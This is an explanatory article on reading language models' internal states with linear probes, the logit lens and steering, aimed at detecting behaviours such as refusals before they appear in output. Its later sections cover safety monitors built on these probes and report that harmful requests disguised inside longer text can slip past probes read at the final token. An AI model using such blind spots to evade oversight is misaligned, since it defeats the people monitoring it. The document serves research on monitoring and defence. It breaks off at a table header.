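# Reading a language model's internal state to detect behaviour its output does not yet show

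## What a language model computes before it writes a token

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes which small piece of text is likely to come next. Chat assistants and coding agents write everything this way, one piece at a time. To choose each piece, the network computes millions of numbers that users never see but that researchers with access to the network can record. Researchers have found that a weighted sum of a few thousand of these numbers, taken at one fixed place in the computation, can sometimes reveal a behaviour such as a refusal before the text shows any sign of it, and sometimes even if the text never shows it.

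Reading a model's internal state appeals to people who supervise these systems because the output shows a harmful action only after the model has written it. How far to trust such a readout is harder to judge and depends on what the numbers are and how the network computes them.

### From the prompt to the first token

In an example from *Chat templates*, a page of Hugging Face's software documentation, a system message instructs the model to answer in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Software joins the two messages into one text and splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to nostalgebraist's pseudonymous blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020).

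Each token then becomes a vector, an ordered list of numbers (1,600 of them in that GPT-2). The model looks the vector up in a learned table, the embedding matrix, and combines it with information about the token's place in the text. The vector next passes through a stack of layers, 48 in this case. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give the usual range for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, as 12 to 96 layers or more. Every layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at its own position. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, as in the notation of Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, slightly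 simplified:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, while a(ℓ) and f(ℓ) are the contributions of attention and the feed-forward network. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. The stream does no processing, and whatever one layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Every token position has its own stream, so GPT-2's 48 layers compute 2,880 vectors, or about 4.6 million numbers, to produce one token from a 60-token prompt.

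Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weighted sum of "value" vectors, one from that position and one from each earlier position. To set the weights, the model compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each of these positions by taking their dot product (multiplying them number by number and adding up the products). The larger the dot product, the larger the weight. Each layer runs many of these attention units, called heads, in parallel. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook gives the example of a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where "it" could still refer to either noun, and attention at "it" puts heavy weight on both "chicken" and "road".

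In a model that generates text from left to right, the vectors at each position can depend on earlier positions but not later ones. The vectors at the word "helicopters" are therefore the same whatever the user types next. The vectors at the last position of the prompt can depend on the whole prompt, and the model finishes computing them before it writes the first word of the reply.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the final position (a step known as normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit. A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

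p = softmax(U · norm(h(L)))

where U is the unembedding and L the number of the last layer. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The software draws one token at random in these proportions, or simply takes the most probable one, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next. In Hugging Face's example the reply that builds up this way starts with the word "Matey".

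### The fixed end of a chat prompt

According to Hugging Face's documentation, a chat model continues a sequence of tokens like any other language model, and a chat template supplies the conversation's structure. The template inserts markers that show who is speaking, and in many formats it ends the prompt with tokens that open the assistant's reply. Without those opening tokens, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

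In a simple format, every prompt ends with the same two tokens, the word "Assistant" and a colon, whatever its subject. This gives researchers a position that holds the same token in every prompt, so differences between the vectors there must come from the earlier text, through attention. Work on a commercial model has already used this position. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a commentary on their paper, *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, singles out the colon after "Assistant:" as the token right before the reply begins.

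The exact tokens differ between models, even chat models trained from the same base. Some formats have no tokens that open the reply. The prompt for Mistral-7B-Instruct, for instance, ends with the marker that closes the user's message, and that marker can serve the same purpose.

### Behaviours are larger than tokens

A behaviour is a property of a whole response or course of action, such as refusing a request, inserting a flaw into a program or calling a tool (issuing a command to outside software, say to delete a file). One token rarely settles it. An opening "Matey" is good evidence that the model will talk like a pirate, but not of whether what it says will be true. A reply that begins with "I" may continue "can't help with that" or "would be glad to". A flaw in a program may first appear on line 40. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before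 the final answer, so the first token settles even less.

For most behaviours of interest, the next-token probabilities reveal too little about what the model will write later, so the vectors from which the model computes them are a more promising place to look. However, if the prompt demands a one-word answer, yes or no, the logits of those two words give the answer directly.

### Reading the state and changing it

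A state is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position, such as the 1,600 numbers that leave layer 30 of GPT-2 at the final colon. Papers also call it a hidden state or an activation.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the state. For example, a probe might use the state at the colon to predict whether the model will refuse. Nearly all probes in this field are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the state by a fixed weight and add up the results. The weights form a direction in the space of possible states, and the probe score is the projection of the state onto that direction. If a state had only two numbers, (3, 1), and the direction were (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, the score would be 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The user of the probe picks a threshold to turn the score into a yes or a no.

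*Residual Stream & Directions*, a set of explanatory notes, suggests that a weighted sum can be enough to read a feature from a nonlinear network because the nonlinear work may already have happened in earlier layers, leaving only the final reading step linear. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) make the stronger argument that any feature the unembedding can pick up, or that attention can copy from one position to another, must lie in a fixed set of directions, the same in every context, because both operations are linear. They tested this by training a two-layer transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output stage in place of the unembedding. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy on examples outside its training data, while a linear probe on its states reached about 20 per cent. With other random starting points, the model happened to arrange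 its numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded.

The argument is narrower than the title. Saurez and colleagues define the features their theorem covers as ones a linear operation can decode, so only an experiment can show whether "is about to refuse" is such a feature.

The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If two prompts that lead to refusals score 3 and 2, and two that lead to ordinary answers score 2.5 and 1, the refusal scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing probes, but even a probe with a high AUROC needs a threshold before it can be used in practice.

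Another readout, the logit lens, needs no labelled examples. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to a state from a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist, and shows which tokens rank highest. In *interpreting GPT*, the post that proposed the method, GPT-2 processed a sentence containing the word "autoregressive". After "aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" as an early guess and the correct "oregressive" only in later layers. In the same post, nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what a state contains, and newer measurements support this. In the 32-billion-parameter versions of two open model families, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, Lombardo and colleagues found that the logit lens could barely detect the eventual token until the last stretch of layers. A version with a learned correction for each layer already ranked that token first at about 20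 per cent of positions after layer one, so the information was present in a form that the plain unembedding could not pick up. The lens is also limited for studying behaviour because it only produces tokens, and no token in the vocabulary means "will insert a flaw in line forty".

Researchers can also change the state instead of just reading it, which is called steering. While the model runs, they add a multiple of a direction to the state, and the remaining layers work on the altered vector. Adding twice the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the state (3, 1) gives (4.2, 2.6), and the probe score rises from 2.6 to 4.6. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) added a "truth" direction to the state of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B while it judged false claims about the meanings of Spanish words. In their best result for that model, this closed 85 per cent of the gap between its average verdicts on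 false and true claims.

Ablation removes a direction's component from the state. The researcher subtracts the score times the direction, which turns (3, 1) into (1.44, −1.08), a state whose score is zero. The researcher then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers can use both interventions to test whether the model uses what a probe detects, because the probe's accuracy alone does not establish this.

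### Where the method comes from

Linear probes are older than chat models. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached them to every layer of image-recognition networks. In ResNet-50, the error of probes trained to name the object in a picture fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output. Each layer receives all its information about the picture from the layer before it, so the error fell because later layers made that information easier to read. Marks and Tegmark used probes to detect whether simple statements were true, reading the model's state at the closing full stop. They computed a direction by subtracting the mean state of false statements from the mean state of true ones. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, the probes they trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on Spanish vocabulary.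 Those models are now well out of date, and the probes judged statements that the model had read, which is easier than predicting what a model is about to do. To study why such a direction forms, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later came to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions of later tokens.

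## Why the internal state can change while the next token does not

Suppose a probe for refusals gives a high score at the end of a prompt, but the model's most probable next token is "Sure". The probe may still be right. The model may be about to open politely and refuse two sentences later. Its state may have moved towards refusal, but not far enough to make a refusing token more probable than "Sure". Or its state may encode that the request looks harmful, but the rest of the network may not turn this into a refusal. Anyone supervising the model would want to tell these cases apart, because a delayed refusal will appear in the text anyway, and a state close to refusal may produce one if the user rewords the request, but a signal the model never uses may have no consequences.

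### How far the state must move to change the token

The logits depend only on the final state, and this last step is simple enough to work out by hand. Leave normalisation aside at first, and write h for the final state and uA for token A's row of the unembedding matrix, so that A's logit is uA · h. If A leads another token B, its lead, or margin, is

m = (uA − uB) · h

Now add a change d to the state. A's logit changes by uA · d and B's by uB · d, so B overtakes A only if

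(uB − uA) · d > m

A change at right angles to the difference between the unembedding rows for A and B never affects the choice between them, however large it is. A change that favours B leaves A ahead until it exceeds the margin between their logits. To become the top token, B must also beat every other token. In a 2026 post on the geometry of the residual stream, Guda calls this "a margin condition" and stresses that the winning logit only has to be larger than the others.

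In a simple example, the state has three numbers and starts at (2, 1, 0), with uA = (1, 0, 0) and uB = (0, 1, 0).

| State | Logit of A | Logit of B | A's margin | Probability of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (2, 1, 5) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (1.6, 1.5, 0) | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

The move to (2, 1, 5) is longer than the original state, but it leaves both logits unchanged. The move to (1.6, 1.5, 0) is much shorter, but it almost closes the gap between them. If the software always picks the most probable token, it writes A in all three cases, and someone who looked only at the text would see no change. The second move is visible in the logits, because B's probability rises from 0.27 to 0.48. To show that a probe detects something the output does not, a researcher therefore has to compare it with the full logits as well as with the emitted token. Otherwise,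 the probe may only be detecting that B was nearly as probable as A, which the logits already show.

With normalisation, the third number does affect the probabilities in this example. A common version divides the state by the root mean square of its numbers, so a large third number shrinks the other two. Moving to (2, 1, 5) would then lower A's probability from 0.68 to 0.58. A would still be the more likely token, because dividing both logits by the same positive number cannot change their order.

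With a real vocabulary, the final state has less room to change without changing the logits. In the largest GPT-2, the unembedding has about 31 times as many rows as columns. Unless those columns are linearly dependent, the full set of logits determines the normalised final state exactly. A probe on that state can still be useful, because it can detect a pattern spread so thinly over thousands of tokens that no single probability looks unusual. But to find information that is absent from the logits, researchers have to look at earlier layers or at what the normalisation removes.

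Measurements on trained models suggest that much of the variation in a state has little to do with the leading token. Guda compared the unembedding row of the predicted token with the directions along which states vary most from prompt to prompt, and found angles of roughly 84 to 87 degrees. This is only weak evidence that models represent the two separately, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, studied three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. In the late layers, the angle between two states tracked how much their predictions differed, while the length of a state carried information about the context that did not determine the prediction. This is consistent with the final normalisation, which discards the length.

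### How a state affects text further on

Only the unembedding uses the state after the last layer. Later positions have no access to it, so it can influence the rest of the text only through the one token that the software picks.

States in earlier layers can also affect later tokens through attention, because the model computes keys and values from them. For example, attention in layer 21 at any later token can draw on the state that layer 20 produced at the colon before the reply. Information in that state can therefore affect line 40 of a program without changing the logits at the colon.

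For much of a forward pass (one run of the network), the internal state does not yet resemble a prediction, as the logit lens already suggested for Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) applied the lens to Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model with 26 layers. At first the lens mostly returned the token the model had just read, and it began to favour the next token only at around layer 17.

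Guda also changed the internal state directly by rotating a small group of directions about 70 per cent of the way through the network. Guda did this at every step of generation and recorded when the text first differed from the original. Rotating the directions with the greatest variance, excluding the predicted token's own direction, changed the first token for 64 per cent of prompts. When Guda rotated the group with the next greatest variance, the models wrote several identical tokens before the text diverged. With random directions, the text took about 23 tokens on average to diverge. A change in the state can thus leave the next few tokens the same and still alter later text. However, because Guda repeated the rotation at every step, the experiment does not establish that the state at one position shaped what came later. Testing that requires intervening at a single token.

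### Preparation or by-product

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how training a model to predict the next token can also give its internal state information about later tokens. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error over all positions in a text, and the signal that shapes a state has three parts. The first comes from the token right after it. The second comes back from later tokens through attention and favours states that contain information useful at later positions, which is called pre-caching. The third comes from positions that do not involve this state. It affects the state because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position also appears at others, where it may serve no purpose. This is one reason a state can contain information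 that the model never acts on.

Rofin and colleagues tested this account on a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes recovered the contents of squares that did not affect the next legal moves, though less accurately than the contents of squares that did. The difference was explained by the signal from the next token, which was indistinguishable from zero for the irrelevant squares. The other two sources compensated for this missing signal.

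Information about later text can also get into a state without pre-caching. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, use the term "breadcrumbs" for the case where the features that help with the next token also happen to help with later ones. To distinguish this from pre-caching, they trained "myopic" models, in which the error at one position cannot adjust what the network computes at earlier positions. A myopic model can still use its earlier states, but training does not shape those states to help with later tokens.

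A model can compute something before it needs it, as an artificial task shows. At each position the model receives a number x and must output either x itself or the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous inputs. Computing sin(10x) as soon as x arrives doesn't help with the current output, but it means a two-layer network doesn't have to compute ten sines at once later. After ordinary training, linear probes found sin(10x) in the state after the first layer. A second model had myopic training, which ignores how the computation at one position affects later outputs. When the task asked for the sum 30 per cent of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

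On ordinary text, the two training methods gave similar results. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 both ways and measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives the correct token a higher probability. The ordinary model reached 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A version that could not use earlier positions at all reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of earlier context. The gap widened with size in a second family of models, but the largest had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

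Rofin and colleagues repeated the comparison on very small models trained on children's stories and found a much wider gap, 2.53 against 3.29. The data and models differ too much to compare this gap directly with the one for GPT-2. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about as well in the myopic models as in the ordinary ones, so simple grammar does not explain what the ordinary models gained from preparation.

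Rofin and colleagues then tested whether the features in Gemma 2 2B with the most influence on later tokens were also the ones that a linear predictor of upcoming tokens relied on. The correlation was negative at every distance they tried, up to five tokens ahead, which they take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. However, the result applies to general text and short distances, and general text seldom requires a model to compute anything in advance.

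A probe can read information about later tokens equally well whether the model computed it for those tokens or for the current one. How far ahead the probe has to predict matters more in practice. As a control for their work on rhyme, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on general text to predict the token a given number of places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from word frequencies. The task also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models working with an artificial grammar encoded mainly the next few tokens, whereas models that had to find a path encoded comparatively more about tokens further along.

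### Rhymes, articles and paragraphs

A rhyming couplet forces a model to look ahead, because the second line has to end on a word that rhymes with the first. Ma and Rui gave models a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and recorded the state at the line break that followed. The rhyming word came eight tokens later on average. Probes on general text had failed at that distance, but they did far better on couplets. In Google's Gemma 3 family, probes were more accurate at the line break than at the first token of the new line, and the difference in accuracy rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, only the largest models showed a clear advantage for the line break.

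This is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because "fright" is already in the prompt and limits the possible rhymes. A probe at the line break may only be detecting a copy of that word's sound. Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching, replacing the state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the ending to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts. The uncertainty range is wide, at 48 to 78 per cent, because they used only five pairs of prompts. Five attention heads, which carry information from the rhyme word to the line break, accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect.

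In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement at the line break had almost no effect, although probes could read the rhyme there. Replacing the state at "fright", the last word of the first line, worked in both models, so later positions must have taken the rhyme directly from that word. For these models, a probe at the line break predicts the rhyme from a state that does not cause it. The probe could still serve as a warning, but editing that state would not prevent the behaviour.

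*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, building on an earlier finding about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model followed a line about grabbing a carrot with one ending in "rabbit". When researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" at the line break, the model often ended on "habit" instead and changed the earlier words in the line to fit. That evidence was a few examples from a closed model, obtained with a compute-intensive method.

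Maar and colleagues computed the mean internal state over 85 lines for each of two rhymes, then added 1.5 times the difference between the means to the state at a single token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

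To measure such changes in the middle of the line, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. It chose the steered rhyme at close to the rate for unsteered couplets, even though the text no longer contained anything to rhyme with. The steering must therefore have changed the intermediate words to lead to the new ending. Steering at the line break worked mainly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, which agrees with Ma and Rui's patching of Gemma 3 27B. In the other models, steering worked at the last word of the first line.

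The same method worked on plain questions. When Maar and colleagues steered models at the question mark from a noun like "eye" towards one like "heart", the models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. All 23 models showed this planning, though over a very short distance.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if one internal representation causes both the later word and the earlier words that make it fit. Some models met this standard in simple cases, with features for "accountant" that made them write "an". In couplets, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. This seems at odds with Maar and colleagues, who call implicit planning universal. The difference may be partly because steering shows what a model can do when given the goal, and the stricter paper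 also found more planning when the experimenters steered the models.

Whole paragraphs are harder to read in advance. One researcher trained a map from the residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B, at the blank line between two paragraphs, to a separate decoder that wrote a guess at the next paragraph. A language model used as a judge rated 83 per cent of the guesses as being in a similar field to the real paragraph, against 5 per cent for text generated without any context, but only about 4 per cent matched the real paragraph's details even moderately well. The guesses were roughly as good as a continuation written from the paragraph's first five tokens. The earlier text may also have revealed much of the topic, so the result is better evidence that a paragraph's subject can be read in advance than that its content was already determined.

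Some decisions appear in a model's internal state many tokens before they appear in its output. In several experiments, researchers decoded a model's final answer from its internal state before the model had written any of its reasoning.

### What a prompt's state can predict

With fixed weights, the same prompt gives the same state at its end, apart from small rounding differences between computers. A probe therefore cannot add any information about the input, and anyone with the text and a copy of the model could compute the probe's score. The probe can reveal how this particular model processes the text. For example, if someone has trained a model to misbehave when it reads a secret phrase, the phrase is visible in the prompt, but it has that effect only because of the model's weights.

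In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a model's own states help predict its final answer. They had Llama-3.2-3B solve multiple-choice arithmetic problems with written reasoning. At each token of a solution, they generated many alternative continuations to estimate the probability of each final answer from that point on. They then trained a linear probe to predict these probabilities from Llama's state. For comparison, they trained another probe on the states of Gemma-2-2B as it read the same text.

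The probes' loss was measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. It was 0.11 with Llama's own states and 0.19 with Gemma's, against 0.85 for always guessing the most common answer. So another model could extract most of the predictive information from the text, but Llama's states added some more. The experiment used only ten problems, and the probes were tested on new token positions but not necessarily on new problems. Gemma-2-2B is also the smaller model, so the gap may only reflect that its states are less informative about arithmetic.

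Random sampling also limits what a probe can predict. A model may refuse a prompt in 30 per cent of runs and answer it in the rest, starting from the same state each time. The best possible probe can report a probability of 0.3, but nothing in that state can show which runs will end in a refusal. This also limits AUROC. Suppose half the prompts in a test lead to refusals 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. A probe that reported these probabilities exactly would still reach an AUROC of only 0.90 on individual runs, because some refusals come from the low-risk prompts and some answers from the high-risk ones. If the software always takes the most probable token, the prompt determines the whole reply, so this limit disappears in principle. Even then, a linear probe may be unable to extract from one state a result that the model takes hundreds more steps to compute.

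One of Zur and colleagues' problems shows how much a model's answer can depend on a single sampled token. A book sold for 27.50 makes a 10 per cent profit, and the model must work out the profit or loss at 25.75, which is a 3 per cent profit. At the 114th token of its solution the model wrote "loss", and the probabilities shifted sharply towards a 3 per cent loss. Steering towards the correct answer had worked fairly often before that token but almost never worked after it. A readout at the end of the question could at best have given the probability of each answer. Predicting what an agent will do when it calls outside tools involves further uncertainty, because the tools' results are not in the prompt either. A readout taken later in the response can use what has happened so far, but it leaves less time to intervene.

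## Choosing the token position and the layer to read

A simple probe uses only one of the many states a model computes, so the researcher must choose a token position and a layer. The position can change what the probe measures. For example, the same method can detect harmful requests at one token and refusals a few tokens later.

### Comparing prompts at a shared token

States at different tokens differ largely because the tokens themselves differ. Suppose, as a simplification, that a state is the sum of one part from the token and another from the context. A full stop contributes (5, 0), a question mark contributes (0, 5), and a harmful context adds (0.5, 0.5). If a harmful request ends in a full stop and a harmless one ends in a question mark, their last states are (5.5, 0.5) and (0, 5). The difference, (5.5, −4.5), comes mostly from the punctuation. If both requests are followed by a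 colon that contributes (2, 2), the states at the colon are (2.5, 2.5) and (2, 2). Their difference, (0.5, 0.5), comes from the context alone.

This problem can occur in real data. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. Every AdvBench request ended in punctuation and almost no Alpaca request did, so a classifier that checked only the final character reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore stripped the punctuation before fitting any probes.

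The same study compared reading the last token of the bare request with reading the last token after adding the chat template, in four small chat models. Adding the template raised the average AUROC from 0.972 to 0.993. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 69 to 91 per cent. Having every prompt end in the same token may not explain the whole gain, because the template also signals that a reply comes next.

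Other tasks have their own natural shared token. For small models trained on arithmetic, *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) reads the state at the equals sign, where the model must have computed whatever it needs for the first token of the answer. Prompts can still differ in unwanted ways, such as length, topic or style, and attention carries that information to the shared token.

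### What each position depends on

| Where the probe reads | Text the state can depend on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's message | The whole message | The token differs between prompts |
| Last token of the prompt | The whole prompt, including the template's closing markers | Later sampling can still change the outcome |
| Last token before the reasoning | The whole prompt and none of the reasoning | The reasoning may settle the decision |
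| A token inside the response | The prompt and the reply so far | The probe may detect what the text already shows |
| Average over the prompt | For each state, only the text up to its own token | Early states contain little of the request |
| Average over the response | The prompt and a growing part of the reply | It is available only after the model has written the text |

In a model that reasons before it answers, the last token of the prompt and the last token before the reasoning are often the same or close together. If the text names several candidate answers, researchers can also read the model's internal state just before each one.

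### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the internal states at the last token of the user's message and the last token of the template in three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. Such models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a probe trained on typical examples could be detecting either harm or refusal. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

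At each position they computed the mean state of refused harmful requests and the mean state of answered harmless ones. They then scored every mistake by its cosine similarity to each mean (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles):

s(h) = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless)

A positive score means the state is closer to those of the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the message, the mistakes grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model answered still scored as harmful. At the end of the template, the mistakes grouped instead by whether the model refused.

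Subtracting the means at each position gave a harm direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94 per cent with the harm direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction, each at its best layer.

A further test separated the effects of the harm and refusal directions. Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes and "No" otherwise. Adding a direction that represents harm to a harmless request should produce "Certainly", whereas adding one that only promotes refusing words should leave the answer at "No". The harm direction flipped the answers, and the refusal direction generally did not. This is better evidence than the grouping alone. Zhao and colleagues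 also used AdvBench and Alpaca, and the last token can differ between messages, so punctuation may have contributed to the groups there, but it is hard to see how it could have changed the models' answers about harm.

Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof, and later studies have extended it. Llorente-Saguer tested 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, including some that others had altered to stop them refusing. Probes detected harmful requests about as well in the altered models as in the ordinary chat models, with AUROCs within 0.003. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that harmfulness is already readable in base models, and that later training mostly strengthens the step that turns this information into a refusal. *HARC* (2026) extended both directions to tokens inside the response and found that in Llama-3.1-8B they differ most in the late layers.

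The end of the template also contains information about harm, even if information about refusal dominates there when the two conflict. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at this position, the final prompt token, detected harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.946, although changes to later computation could still reverse whether the answer was safe.

The "harm direction" a researcher finds also depends on how they combine token positions. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer fitted two such directions at the same layer, one to the state at the last template token and the other to the maximum of each number in the state across all the prompt's tokens. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, but each worked on states extracted the other way, with average AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98. Llorente-Saguer then subtracted the last-token direction from the recorded states and fitted new probes. The AUROC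 of probes on the last token fell by 0.19 to 0.40, while that of probes on the maximum changed by at most 0.02.

### Before, during and after the reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and must either speak or stay silent. They used Qwen3-8B, which can reason first or answer directly, and trained linear probes to predict its final decision.

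| Position in the reasoning | AUROC for the decision |
|---|---|
| Before it starts | 0.664 |
| 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| At its end | 0.976 |

A classifier using only weighted word counts from the prompt reached 0.631, so the state before the reasoning added little. Some of the missing accuracy may be impossible to recover because the reasoning is sampled randomly. Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision forms late, but the results cover only four positions inside the reasoning, so they cannot show where in the last quarter it forms.

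They also fine-tuned a version of the model to give its decision directly. In that version, a probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997, compared with 0.621 for word counts. A probe at the same position in the same type of model can therefore predict the decision almost perfectly or barely at all, depending on whether the model reasons first.

The figure of 0.976 should be interpreted cautiously, because by the end of the reasoning the model may have already written down its decision. A probe at that position may only recover what a reader could see in the text. The fair comparison would be a classifier that reads the reasoning, but the word-count baseline used only the prompt.

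Some properties are easier to read at earlier positions. Mendi and Bent trained another probe on a property of the input, the kind of help the conversation needed, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. With five categories, its accuracy fell from 0.506 before the reasoning to 0.335 at the end, close to the 0.29 that probes reached on shuffled labels. Information about the decision appeared over the same stretch.

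These results come from one model and 196 examples, mostly conversations cut down to three lines. On full conversations, the state before the reasoning did add a modest amount to the text baseline. Probes trained on the short versions performed near chance on the full ones, so researchers need to train a probe on the kind of text they will use it on.

### Averages over tokens

Instead of choosing one token, a researcher can average over many. For a linear probe with direction w, it makes no difference whether the averaging comes before or after the scoring:

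(1/T) Σ w · h(t) = w · [(1/T) Σ h(t)]

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token first, which also shows where in a text the scores are high. Another option in that paper is attention pooling, where the probe learns how much weight to give each token.

Averaging states across tokens seems to help more with text the model has written than with text it has read. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They measured whether captions with similar states belonged to images that a vision model also represents as similar. The average over 128 generated tokens scored 0.410, higher than any single generated token. The average over the prompt scored 0.184, no better than the best single tokens near the prompt's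 end. One would expect this from a left-to-right model, because states early in the prompt cannot reflect the text that follows and so dilute the average.

The comparison concerns the meaning of captions, so it is only indirect evidence about detecting behaviour. Studies that classify text give mixed results. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting statements about the environment, and the maximum over tokens for social and governance topics. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) tried several alternatives in 18 comparisons. The alternative that computed the direction from averaged states and scored each text by its highest-scoring token never beat the last token.

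A theorem in *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) helps to explain why the last token can miss something. It limits how strongly a change in token i can affect each readout of a text with n tokens:

effect on the last state ≤ K · A(n, i)

effect on the average ≤ K · (1/n) Σ A(j, i), summed over all positions j

A(j, i) adds up the routes through which attention can carry information from token i to token j, and K is the same constant in both lines. If few strong routes lead from a token to the end of the text, the last state can depend on that token only weakly. The average also includes the states at and near the token, where its effect may be larger. Both lines give upper limits, so they can show that a token's influence is small but not that it is large.

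### When the final token misses a harmful request

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested how this limitation affects safety probes. The probes followed the design of SafeSwitch, a system that reads the model's internal state at the final prompt token and starts a separate refusal step if the probe's score is high. If the probe misses a harmful request, that step never runs. Doda used SafeSwitch's published probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained similar ones for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. The training prompts were plainly worded, some harmful and some harmless.

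The tests included harmful requests absent from the probes' training data, the same requests embedded in longer text meant to disguise them, and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the percentage each method flagged.

| Model | Plain harmful, final token | Disguised harmful, final token | Harmless, final token | Disguised harmful, whole sequence | Harmless, whole sequence |
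|---|---|---|---|---|---|
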